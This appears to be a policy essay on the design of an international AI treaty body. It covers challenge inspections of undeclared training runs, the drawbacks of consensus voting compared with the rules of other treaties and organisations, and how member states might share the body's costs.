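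An accuser can lose a great deal if inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a data centre has hosted a forbidden run, but inspectors would find proof of a real violation only half the time, because the operator has a day to wipe its drives. The chance of a clean report is then 60% (the 20% chance that there was no violation plus half of the 80% chance that there was one). After such a report, the government should still be 67% sure that a violation occurred, but the suspect will present the report as an acquittal, and the next accusation will be harder to make.

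The accuser must also show its evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a request to include all appropriate information behind the concern. Sharing a satellite image or an intercepted message may reveal how the accuser obtained it. A source inside a secret AI project would be in particular danger, since only a few dozen people might know the same information.

Retaliation is another deterrent, because a government that demands entry to a rival's most sensitive laboratory should expect the rival to demand entry to one of its own. Diplomats can also nearly always argue for a milder step, such as one more letter, and Blix did so for ten weeks. The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria, although Syria let inspectors visit the site of a suspected reactor only once, in 2008, and then refused further access.

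Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one more dramatic. A request would now look more like a declaration that relations had broken down than a use of the treaty.

Inspections that do not require an accusation have a very different record. New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which it could use without getting the other's approval or alleging a breach. The two countries carried out 328 inspections. Most of what the inspectors checked was already declared, so these inspections were less threatening than a search for a secret site. But the comparison suggests that an AI treaty should give each party a small annual quota of short-notice visits, including to undeclared sites, and expect it to use them all. A government could then inspect a suspected site without announcing its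 suspicion.

Inspection quotas do not prevent a state from refusing further inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. The treaty's joint commission, which decided by consensus, had not met since October 2021.

### One suspected run under three designs

Suppose a government has registered a new data centre as an empty building. Thermal satellite images show that it is drawing power, and an engineer tells a foreign embassy that 100,000 H100s inside have just begun a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit above which MIRI's drafts ban training. The foreign government asks for a challenge inspection the same day. No inspectors are on site, because the register lists no chips there.

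At 50% utilisation, the chips perform about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The run passes the 10^24 limit in under six hours and finishes in a little over 23 days, so no design allows action fast enough to prevent a breach. An inspection can still reveal the breach and may interrupt the run before the model reaches its full ability.

In the proposed committee, all the parties must consider the request, including the suspect. If nobody objects, inspectors could in theory be inside after two days, one for the decision and one for access, when the run is 9% complete. But the suspect can object, and the run will then finish undisturbed. It may also be able to delay the inspection without objecting. If its delegate asks for two weeks to obtain instructions and the others agree, the run will be 60% complete before they discuss the request again.

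Article X of MIRI's September 2025 draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires eight of the 15 council members to approve a challenge inspection. The council can act on a party's request or on analysis by the agency's own staff, so a government that wants to protect a source may not have to make an accusation itself. The draft sets no deadline for the vote, which is odd because it sets deadlines in hours for other steps. If the council took 24 hours, the time the draft allows for seeking consensus on technical changes before a vote, inspectors would arrive after two days.

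The accuser might first ask the suspect for an explanation and wait the full five days for it. The inspectors would then arrive after seven days, when the run is 30% complete and has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator can keep a copy of the partly trained model. MIRI accepts that even a five-day deadline may be too long. The treaty should say clearly that an accuser with good evidence can skip the request for an explanation.

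Eight members can block the inspection by refusing to vote for it, but six could block it by staying away. Article III of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It site requires two thirds of the council, or ten members, to be present for a decision. If six are absent, the other nine cannot vote, even if they all agree. An AI treaty could prevent this by counting absent members towards the quorum in inspection cases, or by letting the inspection proceed if the council fails to meet within a day.

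Under MIRI's November 2025 draft, an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China. Two governments can confer quickly, so if both are willing, inspectors arrive after about two days. Either government can also block an inspection of itself or an ally.

Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before a declared training run above 10^22 FLOP can start, so a disagreement stops the run. If the run is undeclared, a disagreement stops the inspection instead, so a government that hides its training fares better under the voting rules than one that reports it.

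| | Proposed committee | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block | Any party | Eight members by not approving, or six by staying away | The United States or China |
| Earliest access | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Access after a request for clarification | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Share of the run complete on access | 9% to 30% | 9% to 30% | 9% to 30% |
| Share complete if someone blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
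| If the suspect is a member of the deciding body | It can block alone | It needs seven others, or five who stay away | It can block alone |

The designs differ in how many governments a suspect must persuade to stop an investigation. If nobody objects, they are about equally fast, although a committee of 150 delegations would probably need longer than a day. Inspections under existing treaties would be no faster. Inspectors under the test ban could take up to six days to reach the country, by which time the run would be 26% complete. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could take five days to get inside the perimeter, with the run 21% complete.

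Freezing the site would make delay less attractive. As soon as the director-general confirmed that a request was complete, the host would have to cut the data centre's power use to an idle level until inspectors arrived. Thermal satellite images or a meter on the supply line could show whether it had. If the freeze took effect within six hours, only about 1% of the run would be complete. But at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, idling 100,000 H100s would cost their owner nearly $5 million a day, so the accuser should have to pay if the council later found the request abusive. A guilty government might ignore the freeze, but the other parties could detect this without entering the building.

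### Taking away the suspect's vote

The obvious way to fix the committee is to exclude the accused party from the decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly excludes both the accused and the accuser. The test ban treaty is less clear. It lets both take part in the council's deliberations "without voting", but the US commentary explains this mainly as a way for states without a council seat to be heard. An AI treaty should make the exclusion explicit.

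Excluding the suspect from the vote makes no difference in MIRI's September draft, because a majority is eight votes with either 15 or 14 members. In the committee, which decides by consensus, it removes the most predictable objection, but one ally of the suspect can still object. A government hiding a run of this size would presumably secure an ally beforehand, and it could choose from more than a hundred parties. Without defending the run, the ally could say that the evidence was thin or that it wanted to hear the suspect's explanation first.

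The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, decides by consensus, but in January 1992 its members agreed that they could act against a state that grossly violated its commitments without that state's consent. They used this exception, known as "consensus minus one", to suspend Yugoslavia that July, when no other member was willing to defend it. The exception would not have worked against Russia in 2022 if Belarus had objected, because it removes only the accused state's veto.

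Extending the voting exclusion to the suspect's allies would not solve the problem, because the treaty would have to define an ally and formal alliances are a poor guide. All 32 NATO members would lose their votes whenever one of them was the suspect, while a state that depended on the suspect for loans or weapons could still vote. The parties would argue about who could vote while the training run continued.

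Excluding the suspected party from the decision would have a more drastic effect in the November draft, because the United States would decide alone if China were the suspect, and vice versa. Each would in effect have a right to inspect the other on demand. That may be the best arrangement for two rivals. It resembles New START's quotas, and the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, so deleting the requirement for consensus would turn that ceiling into a quota. Both governments would have a reason not to abuse the right, since the other could respond in kind.

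For a larger treaty, it would be better to allow investigations without the consent of the state being investigated. The OSCE has a procedure for this too. Under its Moscow Mechanism, which members agreed in 1991, ten states can together send experts to investigate a serious human rights problem in another member, whether or not it consents. This is unusual in the OSCE, where one objection can stop almost anything else. Seventeen states used the mechanism over Belarus in 2020, and 45 used it over the war in Ukraine in 2022. Belarus refused to cooperate, but the investigation still led to a published report, based on interviews and documents.

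The committee could keep consensus for its general policy but let any five parties, or the head of the secretariat, start an inspection unless three quarters of a council voted within 12 hours to stop it. Five hostile governments could use this rule to harass a company with repeated inspections. A yearly limit on requests from each group of accusers would help, as would the power to charge them for abusive requests. The test ban treaty also lets its council suspend an abuser's right to request inspections and to serve on the council.

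The accused should have a hearing, but it need not take place before the inspectors set out. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the suspected state learns of an inspection request within six hours. This early warning does little harm when the evidence is a radioactive crater, but a data centre's operator could use it to delete logs. An AI treaty could delay the hearing until the inspectors reach the site.

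### What may follow a finding

In both MIRI drafts, the council decides whether the facts established by an inspection amount to a breach, under the same rule that governs inspections. The November draft therefore gives the United States and China a second veto. Either could admit inspectors who found a prohibited training run, then block the finding of a breach. In the committee, which works by consensus, every party could block a finding. A treaty can reduce this problem by letting the secretariat publish whether the facts crossed a numerical limit, so that the delegates decide only on the response.

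**Publication** is the hardest consequence to block, provided the treaty makes it automatic. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors' final report goes promptly to every party, before the council has reviewed it. The test ban treaty does much the same, after giving the inspected state 48 hours to comment and to point out secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it does not let the secretariat state any conclusion about compliance. For AI, a report that listed 100,000 undeclared chips and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need little interpretation, while a report on whether a company had disguised forbidden research as permitted research would need a great deal.

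The committee could refer a case to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them, so referral would be almost useless against the governments most able to train a forbidden model. It might work against a smaller state that no permanent member was willing to protect.

A treaty can punish a violator through **loss of rights**. Under the test ban, the plenary can suspend a state's rights and privileges if it fails to correct a problem by a set date. Syria's experience suggests that losing a vote does not hurt a state much. Under an AI treaty, the important privilege would be access to chips. In the November draft, the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and any council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore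 immediately stop chips from reaching a suspect without a finding of a violation or China's agreement, and China could do the same. This gives the draft more force than its inspection rule suggests, but it also lets either power punish a country that has done nothing wrong.

**Sanctions by parties** need no collective decision because any government may restrict its own trade within the limits of its other treaties. A formal finding still helps, because governments that act together lose less business to each other and can more easily justify the cost at home. The test ban treaty lets the plenary recommend collective measures that conform with international law. Both MIRI drafts let the council call for sanctions, require more monitoring or order a party to give up AI hardware. A party that had hidden 100,000 chips would be unlikely to hand them over, so the order would mostly serve to justify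 other parties' responses.

Other governments could then attack the hardware, which both drafts permit as a last resort. The council reviews such an attack afterwards but does not have to approve it beforehand. Under the November draft, a government would therefore need its rival's consent to inspect a data centre but not to attack it. Scher and colleagues hope that decisions within hours or days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, but a government has little reason to wait for a ruling that the suspect can veto.

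## Deciding by consensus

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no party formally objects, normally without a vote. The chair asks whether there are objections and, if there are none, declares the proposal adopted. Under the founding agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), only a member present at the meeting can object, so a member's absence counts as consent.

Unanimity is harder to reach than consensus. If 40 of a committee's 150 parties send nobody to a meeting, the committee can still reach consensus, but it cannot be unanimous. A rule that gives only a few states a veto is easier to satisfy than consensus. On the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from the five permanent members, so it can pass even if an elected member votes against it.

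Many bodies also look for agreement before they vote. WAICO's Council must do so, and the UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. Delegates bargain differently when they know that a vote may follow, even if the process can look like consensus from the outside. An objector in WAICO's Council can delay a decision and perhaps win some changes, whereas an objector on the proposed committee could block the decision entirely.

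Someone also has to judge whether an objection prevents consensus. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreement, and the conference's Mexican president declared it adopted anyway, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. An AI treaty that did not define consensus would risk the same dispute, possibly with the United States or China as the objector.

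CCAMLR, the Antarctic commission that the proposed committee most resembles, requires consensus on matters of substance and only a simple majority on everything else. But consensus is needed even to decide whether a matter is one of substance, so any member can prevent a majority vote by insisting that it is. Members can also opt out of a conservation measure by declaring within 90 days of its passing that they can't accept it. That exemption would undermine an AI treaty, because China would gain little from a cap on training if the United States could opt out of it.

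The two MIRI drafts use consensus in different places. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues requires it for all "proactive" council decisions, and a proposal that fails to get consensus lapses. The September draft requires only a majority of the council for most decisions, but two thirds to appoint or recall the director-general. To amend the treaty, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

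### The case for consensus

Existing treaties only partly support the usual argument for consensus, that powerful states will not join a body that can outvote them. The United States and China both belong to the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance, and both sit on the IAEA's board, which takes most decisions by simple majority. But they have kept the right to refuse new obligations, since a single vote against an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention defeats it. Governments seem more willing to be outvoted on how a treaty applies than on what it requires.

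That distinction is hard to draw for AI. Lowering a training threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP is nominally a technical adjustment, but it could shut down research programmes worth billions of dollars. A government that would accept a majority vote on the rules for sealing a server rack might well refuse to accept one on the threshold.

Supporters also argue that states are more likely to obey rules they have agreed to. But the Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, in a Geneva negotiating body that worked by consensus, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rules that everyone accepts may also be easy to obey because they require little, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned. The argument is stronger for duties that require active effort. If a majority orders a reluctant government to pass a law admitting inspectors, it can delay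 the bill or fill it with exceptions without openly defying the treaty.

Finally, the fact that no outside force can compel a great power justifies a veto for two or three governments at most. It is a good reason to get American and Chinese consent before ordering either country to switch off a data centre, but it doesn't explain why Brunei should be able to stop a decision that both of them have accepted. Nor does it apply to decisions that other parties can carry out by themselves, such as publishing a report or refusing to sell chips to a violator.

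Small states have a different reason to want consensus. They may suspect that the alternative is a council on which they have no seat, as in the November draft. A veto, even one they never use, gives the large powers a reason to consult them.

### What theory predicts

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated a voting rule as a trade-off between two costs. Suppose that K of a group's N members must agree before the group can act. The cost of being outvoted, C(K), is what a member expects to lose from decisions it opposes. It falls as K rises and reaches zero at K = N, when nothing can pass without that member's consent. The cost of reaching a decision, D(K), is the time and bargaining it takes to get K members to agree. It rises with K, and very steeply near N, because each of the last few members knows that the others need it and can demand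 a price. The best rule is the value of K that minimises

C(K) + D(K)

In this theory, neither a simple majority nor unanimity has special status. The best voting threshold depends on the subject, so a group can sensibly use several rules. Unanimity suits decisions that can wait and that could do a member great harm. For an AI committee, another drawback of slow decisions is that a violator can train models while delegates talk.

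Buchanan and Tullock mainly had citizens in mind, and a state can make outvoted citizens obey. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli asked what happens when nobody can, in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). In their model, countries meet repeatedly and decide each time whether to act together. An outvoted country complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than it would save by defying the decision now. In simplified form, it complies if

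c ≤ v × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Here c is what the country loses by complying now, and v is the value of cooperation in each later year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the country values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today. Suppose that the country loses 10 by complying and that cooperation is worth 1 a year. If δ is 0.95, future cooperation is worth 19, so the country complies, but if δ is 0.9, it is worth only 9, so the country defies the decision.

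Maggi and Morelli found that sufficiently patient countries should use whatever majority rule would be best if decisions were enforceable. For less patient countries, unanimity is best, because no country then has to carry out a decision it dislikes. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for the committee's consensus rule, since a government that expects the AI race to be decided within two years will care little about cooperation in ten.

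But the result concerns joint action that everyone might benefit from. A violator never benefits from its own punishment, so a unanimity rule prevents the punishment. The parties can also change the numbers in the formula. If they can cut off a defiant state's supply of chips, states have more to lose by defying a decision, and majority decisions become easier to sustain.

Requiring unanimity leads to weak rules. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described this in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", if all the significant parties must agree and each judges a measure only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. Suppose five governments would each prefer some cap on training compute to none, and the strictest caps they would accept are 10^23, 10^24, 10^24,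 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The strictest cap they could adopt by consensus is 10^26 FLOP, whereas a majority of three could adopt a cap of 10^24, which is a hundred times stricter.

The law no longer holds once parties exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The most reluctant government might accept 10^25 in return for access to chips or the end of a trade restriction. But every government then has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

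### How the odds fall as parties join

A simple model shows why size matters so much. If each of n parties objects to a proposal with probability p, independently of the others, the proposal passes with probability

(1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 2%, so each party objects to one proposal in fifty. The last column shows how rarely each party would have to object for 90% of proposals to pass.

| Parties | Body of that size | Chance that a proposal passes | Objection rate needed for 90% to pass |
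|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Council in MIRI's November draft | 96% | 5.1% |
| 15 | Council in MIRI's September draft | 74% | 0.7% |
| 38 | WAICO, if all founders ratify | 46% | 0.3% |
| 100 | A large treaty | 13% | 0.1% |
| 193 | All members of the UN | 2% | 0.05% |

Majority voting is far less sensitive to occasional objections than consensus is. If 100 parties each objected 30% of the time, a proposal would still pass about 78% of the time under a two-thirds rule, but essentially never under consensus.

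Parties' objections are not independent in practice, however. EU members usually take a common position, and smaller states often follow a powerful ally. If 100 parties acted as ten blocs, each objecting to 2% of proposals, 82% of proposals would pass. Objections also cluster on certain proposals. Suppose that nine proposals in ten are routine and the rest are contentious, and that each party objects to 0.1% of the routine ones and 19.1% of the contentious ones. The average is still 2%, and 100 parties would pass 81% of all proposals, but almost every contentious proposal would fail. A consensus body can therefore adopt dozens of decisions a year without settling any important question.

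The probability of an objection also varies. Delegates rewrite a proposal until the objectors give in, which makes it more likely to pass and less likely to achieve much. Having a veto also tempts governments to object to proposals they could accept, so that they can trade their consent for something else. But governments that dislike a proposal may stay silent when they expect Russia to block it, so outsiders can't learn much about a proposal's real support from the number of objections.

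### Four consensus bodies in 2026

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, shows how a consensus rule can stop work before it starts. All its members must agree on the mandate of each negotiating committee, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The Conference finished negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996 and has not produced a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, but Pakistan, fearing it would be left with a smaller stock than India, blocked the steps needed to begin. In February 2024 Guterres spoke of the forum's "paralysis and deadlock", according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024).

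The Conference on Disarmament agreed on an agenda for 2026, which begins with nuclear disarmament. By the last part of the session, its Pakistani president was appealing for flexibility so that members could adopt the annual report on time. The president also defended the forum, arguing that a bus is not to blame if its passengers cannot agree where to go (APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)).

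The test ban gives some evidence on whether that is right. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text in the Conference. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it three weeks later by 158 votes to 3. The decision rule clearly mattered, because the treaty passed in the second body despite the same opposition. But it can't take effect until India and 43 other named states ratify it. India has never signed, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

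The biological weapons talks have progressed very slowly. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections after six years of negotiation, and the convention still has no inspectorate. Its parties set up a working group in 2022 to consider seven subjects, including verification. When the group's December 2025 session ended, delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft report, according to CBW Events (2025), a website that follows the talks. Further sessions in February and August 2026 ended with procedural reports, which record little except that the meetings took place.

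The drafting method partly explains the pace. Delegates first agree on wording in informal groups, and the draft shows it in yellow. It turns green only when they agree on it again in a formal meeting, a step that caused difficulties in August, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). In effect, every delegation can object to each passage twice. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress in August on reporting schedules for a new scientific mechanism but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials. The group's last five days of negotiation begin on 7 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

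CCAMLR's members promised in 2009 to create a system of marine reserves around Antarctica. They have created two, and *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that their October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without another. Argentina and Chile had made progress on a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, with support from Brazil and Uruguay. *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) reports that China and Russia have blocked new reserves throughout the decade. However, China now seems to have proposed one of its own.

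Requiring consensus can also cause existing rules to lapse. CCAMLR had a measure that spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, across several areas. It had an expiry date, and in 2024 members could not agree to renew it. The next season, fishing boats concentrated on the best areas and reached the overall limit so quickly that the fishery closed in August, four months early. The October 2026 meeting produced no revised rules either (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). If an AI treaty's thresholds expired unless the parties renewed them by consensus, a single government could end them by refusing to renew them.

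The talks most closely related to AI concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), its members have agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

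They could not agree on what counts as such a weapon. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description, while most states wanted to delete it because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that only injures people. States also disagreed about whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them. Bruun and colleagues see these arguments as a sign of deeper disagreement about which weapons any new rules should cover. An AI committee could expect similar arguments over terms such as "training run", since a small change in the definition could exempt a whole research programme.

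The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. On the first day, Russia held up the meeting with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). On 21 November the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

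The parties did agree that the experts should draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was less impressed. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which only covered elements of a possible instrument. But Underdal's law also predicts this outcome, and the timetable would be far too slow for regulating frontier AI. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall ninefold during those two years.

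### Where consensus has worked

The Conference on Disarmament completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 under the same consensus rule that has kept it deadlocked since 1996. The Cold War was over, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Neither agreement required a major power to give up a weapon it depended on. Frontier AI is a much harder case, because companies and armed forces already use it and have spent enormous sums on it.

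CCAMLR's reserve in the Ross Sea shows that consensus can produce a meaningful agreement when members with more to lose are persuaded to join. The United States and New Zealand originally proposed protecting about 2.3 million square kilometres. During the talks they cut the area to 1.55 million, added a zone for krill research and agreed that the reserve would expire after 35 years. China dropped its opposition in 2015 and Russia in 2016. The reserve is still one of the largest marine reserves in the world, but agreement took about five years, and AI models change much faster than fish stocks.

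Consensus seems to come more easily when a vote is possible. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its text let a majority of the parties decide whether to extend it. By the time they met in 1995, more than half had backed a permanent extension. The opponents knew they would lose a vote, so the conference adopted the extension without one. Later review conferences, which by custom need consensus on a final document, have done worse. Russia alone blocked the document in 2022, and disputes stymied the 2026 conference as well (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

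The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, may be the best precedent for compute thresholds. Its parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its lists, and the new schedule binds even those that voted against it. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice, the parties have made these adjustments by consensus. However, substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and no government thought the chemicals would decide the balance of power.

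### Ways out of deadlock

In MIRI's September draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus on a technical change proposed by the director-general. After that, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows 24 hours, but then requires a two-thirds majority. Since only ten of the draft's 15 council members must be present, six could change a compute threshold worldwide. A majority that is sure of its votes may also wait out the 24 hours without negotiating. A longer deadline and a two-thirds requirement would give it more reason to negotiate, but would slow the decision.

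**Adoption unless someone objects.** The secretariat circulates a proposal, which takes effect on a set date unless a party objects in writing. Governments that are silent or absent no longer delay a decision, and a government that wants to stop a measure has to put its name to the objection. This works well for routine matters. But if one objection is enough to block a proposal, contentious proposals fail just as they do under ordinary consensus. Governments that overlooked the notice may also feel little duty to carry out the decision.

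SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, makes amendments harder to block. Changes to its technical rules take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant fleet. An AI treaty could use computing capacity instead of fleet size. Pilz and colleagues report that the United States has about 75% of that capacity and China about 15%, so the United States could block any amendment alone but China could not. China would be unlikely to accept that, so the treaty would need a different threshold or a limit on any one party's weight.

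**Consensus minus one.** The OSCE's rule for gross violations ignores the objection of the accused state, but that state's allies can still object. More fundamentally, the rule doesn't suit general rules. When the committee is choosing a threshold, no state is accused, so the treaty has no reason to disregard one party's objection over another's. The treaty could instead ignore a fixed number of objections, whoever makes them. In the model with 100 parties, ignoring one objection raises the chance of passing from 13% to 40%, and ignoring three raises it to 86%. In practice the gain would be smaller on contentious proposals, because a determined opponent would look for three other parties to object with it.

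Under **reverse consensus**, a decision takes effect unless every party agrees to stop it. The WTO has used this rule for trade rulings since 1995. Before then, a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it. Now the winner would also have to agree to block it, so the adoption of rulings is practically automatic.

The WTO left a gap, however, because appointing judges to its appeals body still required ordinary consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, and the ruling does not take effect while the appeal is pending. Any AI treaty that makes decisions automatic must therefore also prevent a single government from blocking the appointment of the people who make them.

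Reverse consensus also lets a single party block the rejection of a decision. If the secretariat proposed cutting the training threshold from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP, one government could keep that cut in force against the wishes of all the others, perhaps because it had no AI industry and wanted to hurt a rival that did. The rule suits findings of fact by independent experts, which should not depend on what governments prefer. For policy, it would be safer to let a two-thirds majority of a council stop a measure.

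**Temporary powers for the director.** Both MIRI drafts allow the director-general to make urgent changes for 30 days to compute thresholds, the size of the clusters that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. Under the September draft, a majority of the council can extend a change, but under the November draft, both the United States and China must agree. If either refuses, the change expires after delaying affected developers by a month.

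The November draft gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions and does not clearly exempt urgent measures during the first 30 days. If the veto applies from the first day, the director has no emergency power against either government. The treaty should say that an urgent measure stands until the council votes on it, and that the council must vote within the 30 days. However, a mistaken or biased director could use emergency power to halt legitimate work in dozens of countries. The council's power to recall the director offers some protection, but under the November draft recall also appears to need both governments' agreement.

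States that want stronger rules can leave a consensus forum and negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues mention the UN General Assembly, which doesn't require consensus, as another possible venue for rules on autonomous weapons. The drawback is that reluctant states stay out. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munitions treaty. A landmine ban can still save lives in the countries that accept it, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the computing capacity it was meant to control.

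### Which decisions suit consensus

When a committee that decides by consensus fails to agree, the existing rule stays in place. This does little harm if that rule is safe and the decision can wait. It is dangerous if delay helps a violator or if the rule loses its effect over time, as a fixed compute threshold does. The committee could therefore reasonably require consensus to raise a threshold but not to lower it.

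| Decision | Suitable rule | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the treaty's purpose, main duties or voting rules | Consensus | The existing treaty continues |
| Raising a compute threshold | Consensus | The stricter limit stays |
| Lowering a compute threshold | Automatic yearly cuts that two thirds of the council can stop | The limit keeps falling |
| Urgent restrictions | The director-general acts, then the council votes by majority | The restriction lasts until the vote |
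| Appointing the director-general | Two-thirds majority | A deputy takes over |
| Findings of fact | The secretariat publishes them | No agreement needed |

Consensus is most clearly unsuitable for inspections, for the reasons in the previous section. It is also unsuitable for the annual budget, which cannot wait until every member agrees.

The automatic cuts would be the hardest part to negotiate. Governments would have to agree on the yearly rate before they signed, even though estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. They could start with a cautious threefold cut and let the council change the rate later by a double majority like the Montreal Protocol's. A faster rate would need the support of two thirds of the council, including most of the members with large computing capacity and most of the others. Neither the United States nor China could block the change alone if the first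 group had six or seven members, but either could if it had only two, and both governments would know this when they negotiated who belonged to that group.

The treaty should also specify which decisions belong in each category, because a government that expects to lose a vote will claim the matter requires consensus. CCAMLR settles such disputes by consensus, which gives the objector a second veto. An AI treaty could let the chair rule on doubtful cases and allow a majority to overturn the ruling.

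## Paying for the committee fairly

In the proposed design, the parties share the committee's costs "equitably". The word has at least four meanings, and governments can all accept it because it doesn't commit them to a formula.

The simplest method is to charge every party the same amount, since each has one seat and, under consensus, the same power to block a decision. Most UN bodies instead charge by ability to pay, which in practice means national income. This lets poor countries afford membership, but income has little to do with AI. A rich country with no frontier developers could pay more than a poorer one with many data centres.

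A treaty can also charge the states whose activities make supervision necessary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has to destroy chemical weapons normally pays for the inspectors who verify the destruction. For AI, states with many chips would pay, but how much each owes would depend on whether the charge reflects the cost of inspecting the chips or the danger they pose. One data centre with 100,000 chips is more dangerous than 1,000 sites with 100 chips each, but far cheaper to inspect.

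States could pay according to how much they benefit. Everyone would benefit if the committee prevented a catastrophe, but nobody can measure the value of preventing one, and each government would have a reason to understate its benefit. The United States and China would also each learn what the other was doing, which is an argument for charging them more than their income alone would justify.

### The UN scale of assessments

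The UN divides its regular budget by a scale that it revises every three years. The current version, in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), covers 2025 to 2027. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each country starts with its gross national income in dollars, averaged over three years and over six.
2. Developing countries deduct an allowance for their foreign debt.
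3. A country whose income per person is below the world average gets a further reduction, equal to 80% of the gap. If its income per person is half the average, for example, the UN counts only 60% of its income. Richer countries make up the difference.
4. No country pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%.

The table lists the ten largest payers and what each would owe if every UN member joined an AI treaty with a budget of $200 million a year.

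| Country | Share of the UN budget | Payment towards $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $44.0 million |
| China | 20.004% | $40.0 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $13.9 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $11.4 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $8.0 million |
| France | 3.858% | $7.7 million |
| Italy | 2.813% | $5.6 million |
| Canada | 2.543% | $5.1 million |
| South Korea | 2.349% | $4.7 million |
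| Russia | 2.094% | $4.2 million |

These ten countries pay 72% of the UN's regular budget. Lesotho and Tuvalu pay the minimum, which here would be $2,000. The ceiling mainly helps the United States, which earns more than a quarter of the world's income, but it also limits how much the UN depends on any one government.

A treaty that uses the UN's percentages but has fewer parties has to raise them so that they still add up to 100. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has 173 members, but without the United States and several other rich countries, the members' UN shares come to only 62.5%. China therefore rises to the 22% ceiling, and most of the others pay about 1.8 times their UN percentage. Brazil's share rises from 1.411% to 2.164% under a biosafety protocol that the United States has not joined, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025). If a large economy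 stayed out of an AI treaty, the parties would likewise pay more, and the committee would be able to inspect less AI development.

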